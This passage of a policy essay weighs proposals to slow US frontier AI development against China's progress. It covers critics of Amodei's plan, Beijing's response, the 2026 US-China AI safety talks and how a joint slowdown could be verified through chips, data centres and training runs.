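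Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. He thinks a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would harm America's chances of doing either. Inspections and pre-release tests depend on somebody staying in charge of a model, and nobody can once people have downloaded it. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI.

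The argument about open weights is only partly convincing. American frontier companies already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, so pacing those companies would take little away from American open-weight models. But strict tests could discourage the companies that do publish weights. Holding back closed models, as Anthropic is now doing, could also send more customers to Chinese models.

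Leavy and Amodei both want America to reach superintelligence before China. Leavy treats any slowdown as lost ground in the race, whereas Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough to give some of it up. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's brief reply to the China objection in November was that America has other ways of restraining China and must weigh the danger from China against the danger from unsafe AI. That is a good defence of modest measures but a much weaker one of the extra year or two he hopes to gain.

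### The reply from Beijing

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and the foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Trump was rejecting the plan that same week, but the commerce ministry, as Stan points out, treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

The Global Times, a state newspaper, gathered three researchers for fuller arguments. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually need Chinese cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that a company whose technology supposedly decides national security has become "strategic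 infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. This view may explain why Beijing read the essay as a statement of American policy.

Xiang describes the plan accurately. Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Countries sometimes negotiate with rivals they are also trying to hold back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. But a Chinese official reading the essays would find a lot about what China should lose and very little about what it would get for slowing down.

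### Too weak, or too convenient

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but considers Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can improve the industry by leading it, because a leader that races towards superintelligence makes others race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks the good example Anthropic sets outweighs this, and says other companies copy its safety practices once they see that those practices attract recruits.

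This criticism also applies to China. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, then when Anthropic moves the frontier forward by a month, Chinese models also move forward by about two weeks. Chinese developers copy abilities much more readily than safety practices.

Other critics think the plan suits Anthropic too well. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and finds his claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

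Anthropic would gain from chip controls that weakened its Chinese competitors. The delay and the pause on releases are harder to explain as self-interest. They may be good publicity, but they also have a real downside for Anthropic, which announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors were presumably hoping for new products.

### Six ways to treat the lead

The proposals differ in what they do about the lead, and a country could combine several of them.

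| Design | What it concedes | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow all American developers and use the time for safety | Part of the lead | One company refuses, or the safety work doesn't get done |
| Protect the lead with chip and distillation controls | No capability, but some goodwill | Smuggling, rented chips or a change of policy |
| Slow only research that AI does on itself | Little at first, more as AI does more of the research | Outsiders can't see which model did the work |
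| Hold back releases but keep developing | Customers and influence abroad | Theft, or an accident inside a company |
| Slow down only while China meets a condition | An amount fixed in advance | Disputed measurements or a late restart |
| Slow down jointly with China | Depends on the terms | Refusal or cheating |

The core of Amodei's plan is to slow down and give up part of the American lead over China. Nearly every leading American company would have to take part. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

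Of the six designs, only controls on chips and distillation are meant to lengthen the US lead. They don't make anything safer by themselves, because companies could use a longer lead to go on racing each other. They also depend on governments that change their minds, as Washington did over the H20 chip.

**Slowing self-improvement.** If every American company adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, the American lead would shrink by at most 37 days on the Gould and Bostock estimate, or by about 18 if half of Chinese progress depends on America's. That is a small loss for a measure aimed at the most dangerous kind of research. But a company could evade the rule by calling a new model a minor update, so evaluators would need access to internal records to enforce it.

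**Holding back releases** deprives distillers of model outputs to train on, but it leaves fewer outsiders able to test the most dangerous models. Other governments also can't tell how far ahead America is. Beijing could overestimate the American lead and panic, or underestimate it and see no reason to negotiate.

**A conditional slowdown** limits the damage if China doesn't respond. For example, American developers might resume normal speed if China's lag fell below three months. But whether the lag has fallen that far can depend on the index used. Kimi K3's release would have ended the slowdown on the Artificial Analysis index but not on the ECI. Companies that wanted to resume would have reason to prefer the index that showed the smallest lag.

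The condition could instead be how carefully Chinese developers behave. For example, Washington could continue a slowdown only if Beijing required tests for loss of control, or if DeepSeek and Moonshot admitted outside evaluators. That would give Beijing a specific task, and outsiders could see whether it had done it. But China would benefit from the first months of an American slowdown whatever it did, so the offer would work better if each side moved in small steps.

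**A joint slowdown** could either limit how fast both countries advance or set a level that neither may pass. A speed limit would keep America about seven months ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. A ceiling would erase that lead, because American developers would reach it first and stop while Chinese developers caught up, though neither side could then go further. Washington would presumably prefer the speed limit and Beijing the ceiling.

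### What the two governments have discussed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate.

The talks became more concrete after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. They also planned to improve crisis communications between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

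The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out the agenda for the dialogue on 10 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either side to slowing AI development.

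Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it calls for human involvement, which is weaker than human control.

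BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase commits neither side to much until the guardrails are defined. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

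The incident channel is the most useful result so far, but it relies on each side reporting its own failures, and a government might keep quiet about an accident that revealed a secret project. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Still, Singer expects Beijing's position to depend partly on evidence of danger, and a working channel would give Chinese officials more of that evidence.

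### What could each side check?

A joint slowdown needs some way to catch cheating. Singer says the tools for this that AI workers called for in July are essential where there is little trust, but that the science is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

**Data centres** are the easiest thing to check. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite photographs like the ones Epoch AI used for Huawei's site at Horinger. The images show how much computing a building could hold, but not what the computers are doing.

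Chips are harder to count. The range of uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is larger than all of Colossus 2. Inspectors could count new chips more easily, because only a few factories can make them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but the same technology could help verify a treaty.

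A country would find it difficult to hide a large training run, because it occupies so many chips for so long. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take two and a half years at a secret site with 10,000 of the same chips, though better algorithms would shorten that time. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from serving customers, and the two have become more alike because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time answering questions.

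Research is the hardest thing to check because new ideas come from people's heads and from experiments much smaller than a full training run. Embedded evaluators could look at internal logs and models, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But China would be unlikely to let Americans read DeepSeek's records, and Washington would be just as unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, where they might learn the methods that keep America ahead. A neutral body might help if both governments trusted it.

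A treaty limiting large training runs would therefore be much easier to enforce than one limiting AI that improves itself. But self-improvement is one of the two dangers that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. Limits on computing power would slow it indirectly, since automated researchers also need chips, but those limits would have to cover far more of each country's data centres.

### Does pressure on chips help or hurt an agreement?

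The argument that combining a slowdown with controls hurts starts with Beijing's response to Amodei. Chinese officials saw his plan as an attempt to contain their country and rejected both the slowdown and the controls. Singer thinks their reaction came partly from fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. According to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), new American restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit also tested the truce between the two countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit.

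Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety at that summit despite the new restrictions, and he agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Chip pressure evidently doesn't rule out agreements that require little of China. A slowdown would require China to give up much more than a hotline would, so the summit is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown.

The argument for pressure is that it could make China more willing to bargain. China would have little reason to accept a limit if it could easily overtake America, but a joint slowdown would look more attractive if the shortage of chips were going to leave it further behind every year. Relief from export controls is also one of the few things Washington could offer that Beijing badly wants.

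This works only if Washington is willing to relax the controls in return. Amodei's plan treats them as permanent protection for the lead, but still asks China to coordinate. China would gain only safety by slowing down, which might be enough if its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does. They have shown some concern, but not yet enough to make tests for loss of control compulsory in China.

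Easing the controls would also be risky, because China could take the chips, leave the agreement and then race from a much stronger position. Washington could reduce that risk by renting out computing power instead of selling chips, because it can cut off a rented data centre but can't take back a million H200s. American chips with location checks would also be easier to monitor than Huawei's, because only China knows how many of those exist.

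Timing could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. Anthropic expects strict controls to produce a lead of one to two years by 2028, while Chinese officials may expect Huawei to solve its memory problem by about 2030. If Washington believes the first forecast and Beijing the second, each will think it can get better terms by waiting.
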